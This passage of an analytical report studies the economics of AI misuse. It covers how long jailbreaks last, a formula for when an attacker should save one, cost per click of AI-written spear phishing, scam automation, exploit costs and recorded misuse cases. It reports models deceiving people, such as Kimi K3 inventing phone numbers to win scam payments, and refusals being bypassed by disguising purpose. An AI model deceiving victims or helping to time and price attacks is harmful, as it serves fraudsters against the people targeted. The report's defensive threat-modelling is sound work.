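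Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, which is why it prefers the reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They propose an independent organisation that would collect reports, coordinate fixes and publish how long the fixes take for each model. Without such figures, outsiders have to guess how long a jailbreak will last.

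Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks are easier to report. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme in which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding at an agreed time. The programme pays nothing, so someone who could sell a jailbreak might prefer to do that. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to a centre that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI still depends on AI developers choosing to respond.

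### When an attacker should hold a jailbreak back

An attacker who finds a strong jailbreak may do better to save it for a more capable model. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from 2026, describes this choice with a simple model. If the attacker waits Δ months, the expected value of the jailbreak, compared with using it today, is

2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the probability that the jailbreak still works, which halves every h months. The second is the value of using it if it does. τ is the time AI capabilities take to double, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. A jailbreak that could earn $100 now could earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two.

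Waiting is worthwhile as long as the value grows faster, in percentage terms, than the chance of survival shrinks. The value grows at a rate of 1/(τ + Δ) per month and the chance of survival shrinks at a rate of ln 2/h. Setting these equal gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

The post sets τ to the doubling time of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the research group METR. It uses a value of 4.3 months, but METR's estimate in November 2026 was 3.6 months. With the newer figure, waiting is worthwhile once the half-life exceeds about 2.5 months.

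| Half-life | Best delay | Chance that it still works | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 0.7 months | 85% | 1.02 |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 56% | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 13.7 months | 45% | 2.2 |
| 24 months | 31.0 months | 41% | 3.9 |

If a jailbreak's half-life is three months, waiting to use it raises the attacker's expected value by only 2%, which is probably too little to justify the wait. If the half-life is twelve months, waiting more than doubles the expected value, but the jailbreak is more likely than not to fail before the attacker uses it, and someone who has only one may not want to take that risk.

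#### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that an attacker has to choose between using a jailbreak now and using it later. This makes sense if the first use is likely to expose it. But an attacker who can use it a few times without being noticed has no reason to wait, because the jailbreak will still be available when a better AI model arrives.

It also assumes that the chance of survival falls smoothly. In practice, that chance probably drops sharply with each new model, since developers often release better safeguards at the same time. If so, the release that would make a jailbreak more valuable is also the event most likely to end it. If jailbreaking the next model would be worth twice as much to the attacker, waiting makes sense only if the jailbreak has more than a 50% chance of working on it. The post cites an estimate that half of secret software vulnerabilities survive for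 about five years. Jailbreaks may not last nearly as long, because software often keeps the same faulty code for years, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

How the value grows depends on the crime. Models can already write convincing phishing emails, so a fraudster who needs nothing more gains little from a better model. Someone trying to break into well-defended computer networks might fail with the current model and succeed with the next. If the value doubled with each doubling of capability, instead of growing by a fixed amount, the formula would imply that anyone whose jailbreak had a half-life above 3.6 months should wait forever. No real attacker would do that, so the exact delays in the table shouldn't be taken literally.

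Many criminals also need money soon. Suppose the jailbreak has a half-life of twelve months, but the attacker values money half as much for every six months of delay. Together, these are equivalent to a half-life of four months, and the best delay falls from 13.7 months to 2.2. A government agency with a steady budget is therefore much more likely to save jailbreaks than a gang that has to pay its members.

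Finally, saving a jailbreak makes sense only if it is hard to replace, and one that an automated search can find for $58 is not. The model therefore applies best to jailbreaks of the most strongly defended AI systems, because few people can produce those jailbreaks.

### Reading a quiet record

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include spying, extortion and fraud with older Claude models. In the only case that involved Fable or the related Mythos models, somebody illicitly used a model's answers to train another model.

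Strong safeguards could explain this, and Anthropic gives them some of the credit. But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of the period. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or have misused Fable 5 without being caught. Under the timing model, someone may have a working jailbreak and be saving it. According to the post, some people with the skill to make strong jailbreaks may not have tried yet because current models are still too weak for their purposes.

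Seeing no jailbreak in use should reassure a defender more if an attacker who had one would probably have revealed it. Suppose a defender initially thinks there is a 50% chance that some attacker has a jailbreak. If that attacker would have used it visibly during those nine weeks with 90% probability, seeing nothing lowers the defender's estimate to 9%. If the probability was only 20%, seeing nothing lowers the estimate only to 44%.

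The record is therefore more informative about fraud than about spying or a single severe attack. A fraudster earns money only by using the jailbreak, usually many times, and has little reason to wait. Red-team tests are better evidence about patient attackers, because developers pay red-teamers to report what they find.

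## Estimating the labour that remains after the model complies

Once a jailbreak lasts for thousands of uses, most of the cost of attacking each person comes from choosing victims, persuading them and getting their money. When a model takes over some of this work, the cost of that work moves from t (work outside the model) to c (use of the model) in the cost formula, and usually becomes much smaller. The work that still requires human labour limits how large an attack can grow.

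### The choice between scale and effectiveness

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness. Generic phishing emails rarely work, but they are so cheap that they can still be profitable. In spear phishing, the attacker researches each target and writes a tailored message. This works much more often, but it takes skilled labour and "cannot be carried out en masse".

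The report predicted that AI would make the trade-off "less acute", because a system that can research one person and write them a message can do the same for the next at little extra cost. It also predicted that attackers would become less selective and might no longer need to speak their targets' language. The language prediction has come true in scam compounds, where Gressel and colleagues found workers using AI to write to victims in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

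### Tests of automated spear phishing

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) put the cost of an ordinary phishing attempt at 25 cents and that of a fully automated spear-phishing attempt at 34 cents, already a small difference. It was less clear whether the automated messages would work as well as an expert's.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited mainly through universities and told to expect marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups and counted how many clicked on a link. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote without human help, and 56% for AI emails that a person checked and sometimes edited.

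*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that researchers who did the AI's work by hand for four targets spent about 34 minutes on each, while the AI did it for about four cents.

With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, so the experiment did not compare the AI with an expert who tailors every message.

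Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, compared generic, AI-personalised and hand-personalised emails in an experiment with about 7,700 people at a university, as part of its training against phishing. Given only an email address, their software searched the web for it, summarised what it found about the person and wrote an email. The generic emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, the AI-personalised emails 10.0% and the hand-personalised emails 24.2%.

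Human work was therefore still much more effective, though Czybik and colleagues used only open-weight models on their own computers and made little effort to optimise the attack. A better model might narrow the gap. Even with this gap, the AI emails cost far less per click. The table uses Czybik and colleagues' click rates and their estimate of three cents per AI email. The cost of human work is 34 minutes at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use. Every email also costs one cent to send.

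| Type of email | Click rate | Cost per email | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | $0.01 | $0.26 |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | $0.04 | $0.40 |
| Personalised by hand | 24.2% | $3.07 | $12.70 |

A click on an AI-personalised email costs about a thirtieth as much as a click on a hand-written one. Generic emails are still the cheapest, so a fraudster with an unlimited supply of addresses has little reason to personalise. An attacker targeting one organisation has a limited list of addresses, and personalising with AI can get two and a half times as many clicks from that list for three more cents per person.

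Most participants in these experiments studied or worked at universities. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a similar test on 108 older volunteers in California, some of whom also clicked.

### How many more people become worth attacking

Herley's condition for attacking everybody, d > C/(G+C), shows how the lower cost affects an attacker's choice of targets. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a successful phishing attack brings in $136. The net gain, G, is this amount minus the cost of the attack, C, so G+C is always $136.

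Spear phishing by hand costs $3.07 per person targeted, so it is profitable only if more than one target in 44 clicks and then loses money. With AI, the cost falls to five cents per person (four for the AI and one for sending the email), and one in 2,720 is enough.

An attacker who ranks people before attacking, as in Herley's model, can do better. The next table shows the most profitable number of people to attack in a population of a million if the attacker ranks 95% of pairs correctly.

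| Viable people | Attacked by hand | Victims | Attacked with AI | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,400 | 425 | 233,000 | 945 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 240 | 12 | 43,000 | 73 |

When one person in a thousand is viable, the lower cost makes it worthwhile to attack 36 times as many people, but the number of victims only doubles. The attacker had already picked out the easiest victims and has to send many emails to find the rest. When one person in ten thousand is viable, the number of victims rises sixfold. The effect Herley describes therefore gives the least protection to people whom attackers used to ignore because too few people like them were worth the effort.

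The table assumes that an AI email works on the same people as a hand-written one. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, AI emails worked on fewer than half as many people, so the real increase in victims would be smaller than the table shows.

The attacker also has to build the software, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours and costs $16,120. To recover that cost, the attacker has to target 10,213 people, assuming that 54% of them click and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, the typical rate for legitimate marketing. At Czybik and colleagues' click rate of 10%, the number rises to about 90,000. Automated spear phishing therefore suits a group that can reuse the software, or a customer who can buy it from such a group.

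### Automating the conversation

Many scams require a conversation, which used to take a person's time for every possible victim. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether ten current models would hold such conversations for a scam common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. The seller offers something for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers.

Squire instructed each model to get the buyer to pay $70 for delivery, or half of it in advance if the buyer hesitated. The instructions did not use the word "scam" and contained no jailbreak. A second copy of the same model played the buyer, who ranged from trusting to guarded. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying in advance, usually by the third turn. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

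The guarded buyers, who wanted to know who they were dealing with, were much harder to cheat. They paid in 21% of conversations where the seller went along with the scam, compared with about 90% for the other buyers. Some models got around their caution by inventing identities. Kimi K3 gave guarded buyers a made-up phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid every time.

Real people might pay much less often than the simulated buyers, who had instructions to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. But the scam could still be viable at a far lower success rate. The average conversation cost 1.5 cents, so if the fee is $35, one paying buyer in 2,300 would cover the cost of the model.

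Gressel and colleagues tested a longer deception on real people. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

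This is weak evidence that AI is better than a real scammer. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the AI's. Installing a free app is also much less risky than handing over savings. The participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment can't show whether an AI would keep a stranger's attention after an unexpected message. It does show that a 2025 model could keep up the pretence for a week, which is the part of the scam that takes the most labour.

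### Why rarely used software becomes worth attacking

Software attacks have a similar trade-off, except that most of the labour comes before the first victim. In Carlini and colleagues' model, an attack breaks even when the profit per victim times the number of victims equals the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit (a program or method that uses the flaw). If that cost is $1,000 and each victim brings in 50 cents, the attacker needs 2,000 victims. A program with 500 users is therefore safe from this attacker, even if it is badly written. If the cost falls to $100, 200 victims are enough.

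Many programs have only a few hundred or a few thousand users. Attackers have mostly ignored them, and so have security researchers, who earn little money or recognition for finding flaws in them. These programs may therefore contain many simple flaws that nobody has looked for.

Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, including three serious ones. They told the developers, but only one replied, which suggests that flaws in such software may also go unfixed for a long time.

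Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw it found. If an attacker made 50 cents per victim, an extension with 180 users would cover that cost. But this leaves out the labour of checking the model's findings, and a person would also have to build the exploits, which the model could not yet do. If each of the 54 checks took an hour at $100 an hour, the total would rise to $5,670, or $1,890 per serious flaw. The attacker would then need 3,780 victims per flaw to break even, several times the number of users any of the extensions had. Carlini and colleagues judged that such attacks were not yet profitable in 2025 but would become so as models improved and prices fell.

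Models can now do much of the work that people had to do in that test. According to Vauda, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned a known flaw in Linux into a working attack in about a day, for less than $2,000. It produced working exploits in 72.4% of attempts on a test where an earlier Claude model almost never succeeded. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, whose parameters it planned to publish. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws than Mythos 5, a model related to Mythos Preview, but much worse at exploiting them.

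AI can also raise the profit from each victim. Ransomware attackers make the same threat to everyone, but some people have backups and others have secrets they would pay much more to protect. When Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 Enron employees, it correctly identified one who was having an affair. Searching all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee, so a blackmailer who demanded $2,000 would break even if one employee in a hundred paid.

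Attackers profit most when the exploit itself delivers the money, as it can with smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested AI agents in a simulation on 200 contracts with known flaws. DeepSeek V4 cost 37 cents per contract, or $74 in total, and yielded $44.7 million in simulated profit. GPT-5.5 yielded the most, $57.4 million. A real attacker would earn far less from the same effort, because most contracts don't have a flaw like these and somebody may already have emptied those that do. But at such low costs, the attacker could afford to search very many contracts.

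### Work that still takes people

Turning access into money is still hard to automate because, as Herley puts it, "few programs output cash". Heiding and colleagues admit that their estimates leave out the time needed to turn a click into revenue, so the estimates probably overstate the profit from every kind of phishing.

AI can do some of this work. The email hijackers in Bursztein and colleagues' study spent three minutes searching each account to judge what it was worth. A model can search a mailbox too, but at $5.47 an hour, three minutes of human work costs 27 cents, less than the 40 cents per mailbox that the cheapest models cost Carlini and colleagues in 2025.

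The supply of money mules is a harder limit to overcome. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 AI-written emails, 54% of recipients click, and 2.35% of those clicks give it access to a bank account. The gang then has access to 127 accounts. If it can recruit only twenty mules a month and each can handle two transfers, it can empty only forty of them. About 3,200 emails would have been enough for that, so making emails cheaper would not increase the gang's income.

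Banks add other obstacles. Carlini and colleagues had a model operate a real bank's website and prepare a $500 transfer, which took 18 steps and cost about $3. The bank asks customers for a second confirmation before sending money to someone new, so a thief who controlled only the web page would still have failed.

Fraudsters who receive payments directly need accounts of their own, though they don't need to break into anyone else's. The delivery-fee scam requires a marketplace listing, a profile that the site doesn't delete and a way to move the money. According to Gressel and colleagues, romance scammers often pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a profile. If a marketplace fraudster paid $70 for documents and the site closed the profile after ten victims, the documents would cost $7 per victim, nearly 300 times as much as the conversation. If the site closed the profile after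 two victims, they would cost $35 per victim and use up a $35 fee.

In romance scams, the most skilled staff take over when it is time to ask for money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this stage was too important to leave to a machine. In the division where 87% of staff worked on the conversations, the other 13% extracted and laundered the money, managed the operation and ran its technology.

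These figures give a rough limit on what automating the conversations could achieve. If AI replaced all of the 87% and the remaining work grew in proportion to the number of victims, each remaining worker could handle about eight times as many victims as the average worker does now. The true limit could be higher, because the scam might not need to add managers and technicians as fast as it adds victims. For the scam to grow much further, AI would have to do the final stage too.

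Better models may take over some of the labour that remains after a model complies. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* already listed payment processing and negotiation with ransomware victims among the tasks that criminals might automate. Physical work, such as obtaining the materials for a chemical weapon, will probably need people for longer. Anyone building a threat model should therefore check whether each remaining task takes judgement, which a better model might supply, or needs something a model can't produce, such as a bank account in a real person's name.

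### Fraud that needs no jailbreak

Squire's models ran the delivery scam without a jailbreak. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused explicit requests for a phishing email, but the researchers got past these refusals with almost no effort, and no model refused to research a target. They point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent. A model that refused every request for a persuasive email would be useless to many honest people.

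The strongest safeguards are also aimed at dangers other than fraud. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud, scams or general financial crime, though Anthropic sets them to block phishing that delivers malware. Anthropic treats research on people from public sources as low-risk and expects to allow many such requests. A fraudster may therefore have to break a strong safeguard if the scam needs the victim to open an infected file, but may not have to if it asks the victim to send $35.

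Making jailbreaks ten times as expensive would make no difference to the second fraudster.

The price of a jailbreak also doesn't show which models will help with such fraud. In Timm and colleagues' tests, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak, while the whole search failed to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol. In Squire's test, a later Grok model, Grok 4.7, refused to take part in any of its 120 conversations, while GPT-6.1 Sol Pro got the buyer to pay in 90. The two tests used different versions, so changes between releases may explain some of the contrast. But someone who used jailbreak prices to choose a model that wouldn't help with delivery-fee scams could easily have chosen the wrong one.

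## Working out which attackers remain

Having to jailbreak a model may stop one attacker but barely hinder another, depending on what they hope to gain, how much money, time and skill they have, and how much risk of arrest they will accept.

### Five kinds of attacker

Opportunists have little skill, little money and no firm plan. They may spend an evening trying to get a model to write malware and then lose interest. If finding a jailbreak takes a few hours of skilled work, that is enough to stop them, unless they can use one that somebody else has found. DW reports that extremists exchange prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. With some models, they may not need a jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism, which built a benchmark for terrorist misuse, found that many models gave meaningful help with bombs or mass-casualty attacks in answer to simple, single questions.

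Organised fraud groups can reuse a jailbreak on many victims, so labour, identity documents and money mules limit them more than jailbreaking does. Fear of exposure also affects which models they use. Scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because the syndicates feared government surveillance.

Skilled criminals, such as ransomware gangs, take so much money from each victim that the price of a jailbreak hardly matters to them. A target that is hard to break into, or that has good backups and refuses to pay, is more likely to stop them.

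States want information or military advantage, and they can hire experts and wait. They also don't need to turn access into money, a step that holds back most thieves. Herley points out that attackers who aren't after money have often succeeded as soon as they get access. A spy who has copied a ministry's emails, for example, doesn't need a money mule. But states may care more about secrecy, since discovery can end an operation's access and reveal its methods.

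People who want to cause mass harm range from a lone person with a grievance to an armed group with thousands of members. The lone person is more likely to lack skill, materials or patience, or to get caught, and is rarely stopped by a lack of money. A group can divide the work, so it needs only one member who can jailbreak a model and another who can work in a laboratory.

### Where the profit condition fails

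If the gain from an attack is unbounded, Herley's profit condition fails and the old rule of defending against every possible attack applies again. Herley rules out unbounded gains for criminals who want money, but leaves open which targets attackers with other motives would choose.

Someone willing to spend any amount on an attack is still limited by their budget, so we should compare the attack's cost with that budget rather than with what they stand to gain. The novice whom Clymer and colleagues consider has less than $30,000. If equipment costs $20,000, the novice can afford a jailbreak that costs $4,000 or $9,000, but at $11,000 the plan fails.

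Even a small increase in the expense or difficulty of attacks makes some fraud schemes unprofitable. The same increase may not affect people who want mass harm unless it pushes an attack past the limit of what they can pay, learn or endure. That limit differs from person to person, and a defender usually doesn't know it.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that terrorist groups with close ties to local people have reasons to avoid indiscriminate killing, because they depend on those people for recruits, resources and legitimacy. A threat model that treats every terrorist group as willing to sacrifice anything for a biological weapon would overcount the attackers to whom the old rule applies.

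### Whether jailbreaking effort matters for biological weapons

People who study AI misuse disagree about whether safeguards that take an expert about ten hours to break do much to prevent biological attacks. One side considers ten hours trivial. Building a biological weapon could take a year or more, and a year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, so the jailbreak would add 0.5% to the work. Even the 100 hours that red-teamers needed for one of Anthropic's stronger designs would add only 5%. On this view, anyone determined enough to finish the rest of the project won't give up over the jailbreak.

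This side can point to the UK AI Security Institute, which by December 2025 had broken every model it had tested, usually within a few hours. This side can also argue that a serious group doesn't need a universal jailbreak if one of its members is good at jailbreaking, since that person can work on each question as it comes up.

The other side replies that ten hours is how long the attack takes an expert. Most people who might want to carry out such an attack lack an expert's skill, and many would give up after a few refusals. Even the volunteers who attacked Anthropic's prototype classifiers for two months never found a universal jailbreak.

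They also argue that narrow help isn't enough for a project that raises hundreds of questions. A novice can't easily tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one, and may discover the mistake only when an experiment fails. Each failed prompt also gives the developer another chance to notice the attempt. Evidence from other fields may not carry over to biology. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon doesn't show that the same model's biological safeguards are weak, and Timm and colleagues' random search found universal jailbreaks for other fields in two models but none for biology.

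A case from Anthropic's September 2026 report gives this side some support. Over several weeks, a researcher in a country where the company doesn't offer its models exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic says its classifiers blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used only the weakest ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company estimates these models provided mostly clerical help. It doesn't claim the researcher meant any harm, and someone with worse intentions might have tried harder to get past the classifiers. But the case shows that a persistent and knowledgeable person can get much less help than the best model could give.

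The two sides are partly talking about different people. Ten hours matters very little to a trained team but may be decisive for a novice working alone. Anthropic says its biological classifiers are meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. The classifiers largely allowed two other researchers' projects on toxins, which could have led to medicines or weapons, because a classifier can't reliably detect an expert's intent.

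Which group is more dangerous remains in dispute. Novices are more numerous and have more to learn from a model, while experts may need less help but are more likely to succeed in the laboratory. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* adds that knowledge has rarely been the only thing holding terrorists back, since they also need materials and organisation. If most would-be attackers fail because they lack materials or organisation, both sides of the dispute overestimate how much the jailbreak matters.

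### Many attackers with a small chance each

A barrier that stops only unskilled people can still be valuable if there are many of them. Suppose that N people would each try to cause a catastrophe with a model's help, that each has a probability q of succeeding, and that their attempts are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With invented numbers, if each person's chance of success, q, is 0.1% and 1,000 people try, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. If getting past the safeguards takes so much skill that only 50 of them can use the model, the probability falls to 5%. The total risk has fallen by more than 90%, even though each of the 50 is as dangerous as before.

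The benefit lasts only as long as the other 950 can't get the jailbreak. If one of the 50 posts it and everyone can use it, the probability returns to 63%. If it reaches only 200 more people, the probability is 22%.

The example also assumes that skill at jailbreaking is unrelated to skill at building weapons. If the two go together, the barrier keeps out the least dangerous people. Suppose the 50 who can jailbreak the model each have a 1% chance of success and the other 950 each have a 0.05% chance. Without the barrier, the probability of at least one success is 62%, almost the same as before. With the barrier, it is still 39%. The barrier keeps out 95% of the attackers in both versions, but in the second it removes less than half of the risk.

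*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) uses the same formula to study cyberattacks and explains why independence matters. If thousands of machines try the same attack on one target, they usually all fail or all succeed. A shared jailbreak has a similar effect. Suppose all 1,000 people rely on one jailbreak, and there is a 50% chance that the developer fixes it before anyone can use it. The probability of at least one success is then half of 63%, or about 32%. If each person instead had a separate jailbreak with the same 50% chance of failing, the probability would be 39%. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases, but several successes are more likely with a shared jailbreak.

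Lohn also breaks each attack into hurdles. If an attacker has to pass n independent hurdles and has a probability p of passing each, q equals pⁿ. Three hurdles with a 10% chance each give the 0.1% in the example. A fourth such hurdle would lower q to 0.01%, and it would take 10,000 attackers, ten times as many, to bring the total risk back to 63%. The hurdles for a weapon might include getting help from a model, getting materials, doing the laboratory work and avoiding the police.

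This works less well against attackers who learn. Suppose an attacker faces n hurdles, has a probability p of passing each one, and can always pass a hurdle again after passing it once. Lohn's formula then gives an average of n(1 − p)/p failed attempts before the attacker has passed them all. With three hurdles and a 10% chance of passing each, that is 27 failures, compared with 999 for an attacker who has to start again after every failure. Against the attacker who learns, the defender depends on detecting the attempts. If each failure carries a 5% risk of discovery, the chance of getting through 27 unnoticed is about 25%. A state or an armed group might be able to keep trying through 27 failures, but a lone person may not.

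### How the predictions compare with recorded misuse

Companies and journalists have described enough cases to test some of these predictions. The Japan Times (August 2025) reported that a hacker had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations within a month and demand between $75,000 and $500,000 for its return. The other cases in the table come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and the company's September 2026 report.

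| Attacker | Targets | Work done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| One extortionist, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Most stages, with a person directing |
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 organisations, of which it breached a handful | 80–90% of the tactical work |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, 2026 | About 50 organisations | Reconnaissance and a continuous search for software flaws |
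| Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group, 2026 | About 200 customers of one software company | Nearly all the work in that breach |
| One political activist, 2026 | 42 organisations, of which at least 14 were breached | Reconnaissance, code review and checking of results |
| Dating-app company, 2026 | At least 25,000 people | Conversations by more than 4,700 invented personas |

The extortionist shows how much a skilled criminal can gain from automation. OODA Loop quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that one person can now do what might have required a team. The ransomware gang modelled earlier made 200 attacks a year with ten members, or about 1.7 per member each month. The extortionist affected ten times as many organisations in one month. That month may have been exceptional, but the comparison is cautious because it counts all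 the gang's attacks, most of which would have failed.

As expected, states didn't attack everyone when attacks became cheap. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the model did most of the rest. In one example from Anthropic, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. At ten minutes each, one person could approve 48 such attacks in an eight-hour day. The real number would have been lower, because somebody had to check for results the model had invented, such as passwords that didn't work. But the group chose only about 30 targets, which suggests that its interests limited the campaign more than its labour costs did.

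The dating-app company fits the prediction for organised fraud. It advertised its service as fully human, but Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 94 for each person it talked to. The company still paid real people to make video calls and follow customers on social media, which a chatbot couldn't do, with about one real person for every three AI personas. It was much more automated than the scams that insiders described in 2025, when trafficked labour was still cheaper.

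The activist is harder to classify. This person wanted to expose members and supporters of a political movement, and built a searchable site with tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so someone else paid for the model. Neither the need to make a profit nor the price of using the model (c) limits an attacker like this.

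#### How often attackers needed a jailbreak

Few of these attackers seem to have needed a jailbreak that took much skill. The Chinese state-sponsored group had to get past Claude's refusals, but it did so by deceiving the model about what the work was for. The dating-app company's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and in a sample of the conversations, Claude stayed in character nearly every time. Neither case fits the idea that misuse is rare because jailbreaking takes skill.

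Refusals slowed some attackers. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building spying software, but a smaller share of the requests whose purpose was disguised. In Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. The group already had the hardware and expertise, and used Claude in place of software engineers.

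#### Whether skill still predicts danger

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score.

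If this is right, sorting attackers by skill alone is a mistake, and what they use the model for may be more informative. The 54 accounts that used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But the score measures how worrying the activity looks, not whether an attack succeeded. The study also covers only people who had already managed to use the model for something harmful enough to get banned, and skill may matter more for getting that far than afterwards.

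#### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence on terrorists comes from a study of the Nigerian group Boko Haram that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models to troubleshoot weapons, improve explosives and plan attacks. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the group used AI at every stage, including reviews after a mission.

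Both main factions had special units that queried the models and passed answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists ran training courses that covered jailbreaking, and about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The units had paid subscriptions on several platforms. When a model refused, trained members worked around the refusal, asked their trainers for help or switched accounts. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and sent their questions up the chain of command.

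This weakens the argument that most would-be attackers lack the skill and patience to jailbreak a model. In the calculation above, a barrier that stops 95% of people acting alone would stop hardly any groups of a hundred in which a few members ask questions for the rest.

The study doesn't settle the dispute over biological weapons, though. It doesn't measure how much the models improved the group's abilities, or claim that they enabled otherwise impossible attacks. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so most of what they described probably concerns older models with weaker safeguards. The group's use of AI remained conventional, but The Decoder quotes Juelich as writing that some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

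### How detection biases the record

Developers catch some kinds of attacker much more easily than others. Suppose each harmful request has a 0.1% chance of leading to an investigation. Someone who sends 10,000 requests for a fraud will almost certainly be investigated, while someone who sends 300 for a weapon project has only a 26% chance. If there were equally many of each, the record of investigated attackers would contain about four times as many fraudsters as people working on weapons.

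Skilled attackers are also better at hiding. Anthropic considers openly stated bad intentions a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated, since experts can usually make their requests look harmless. Stolen access keys help attackers hide too, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. A developer can see only how its own models are used. The dating-app company, for example, used several providers' models for different tasks. A consultant who built a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service lost access to Claude, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working.

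Companies also choose which cases to publish, which adds a second bias. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. These sources can show that a kind of attack happens, but not how common it is.

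Juelich's interviews have different biases: former members may exaggerate what they knew or play down what they did, and those who left may differ from those who stayed. But the interviews revealed a kind of attacker that company records can easily miss. Anthropic's summary of the attackers in its September 2026 report lists spies, criminals, spyware vendors, propagandists and politically motivated individuals, but no terrorist groups. A threat model with a list of attackers based only on such reports would have left out Boko Haram.

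## Choosing which cost to raise

A developer can't raise every cost at once, and a measure that stops one kind of attacker may not affect another. In the cost formula, (F/L + c)/m + t, the attacker largely chooses m, the number of victims per output. Defenders can act on the other four variables.

Stronger classifiers raise F, the cost of finding a jailbreak. This most burdens opportunists and people planning a single attack alone, who can't spread the cost over many victims. Patches and monitoring reduce L, the number of uses before the jailbreak fails. This hurts attackers who need the model repeatedly, but does little to stop a fraudster who uses it once and sends the same answer to a million people.

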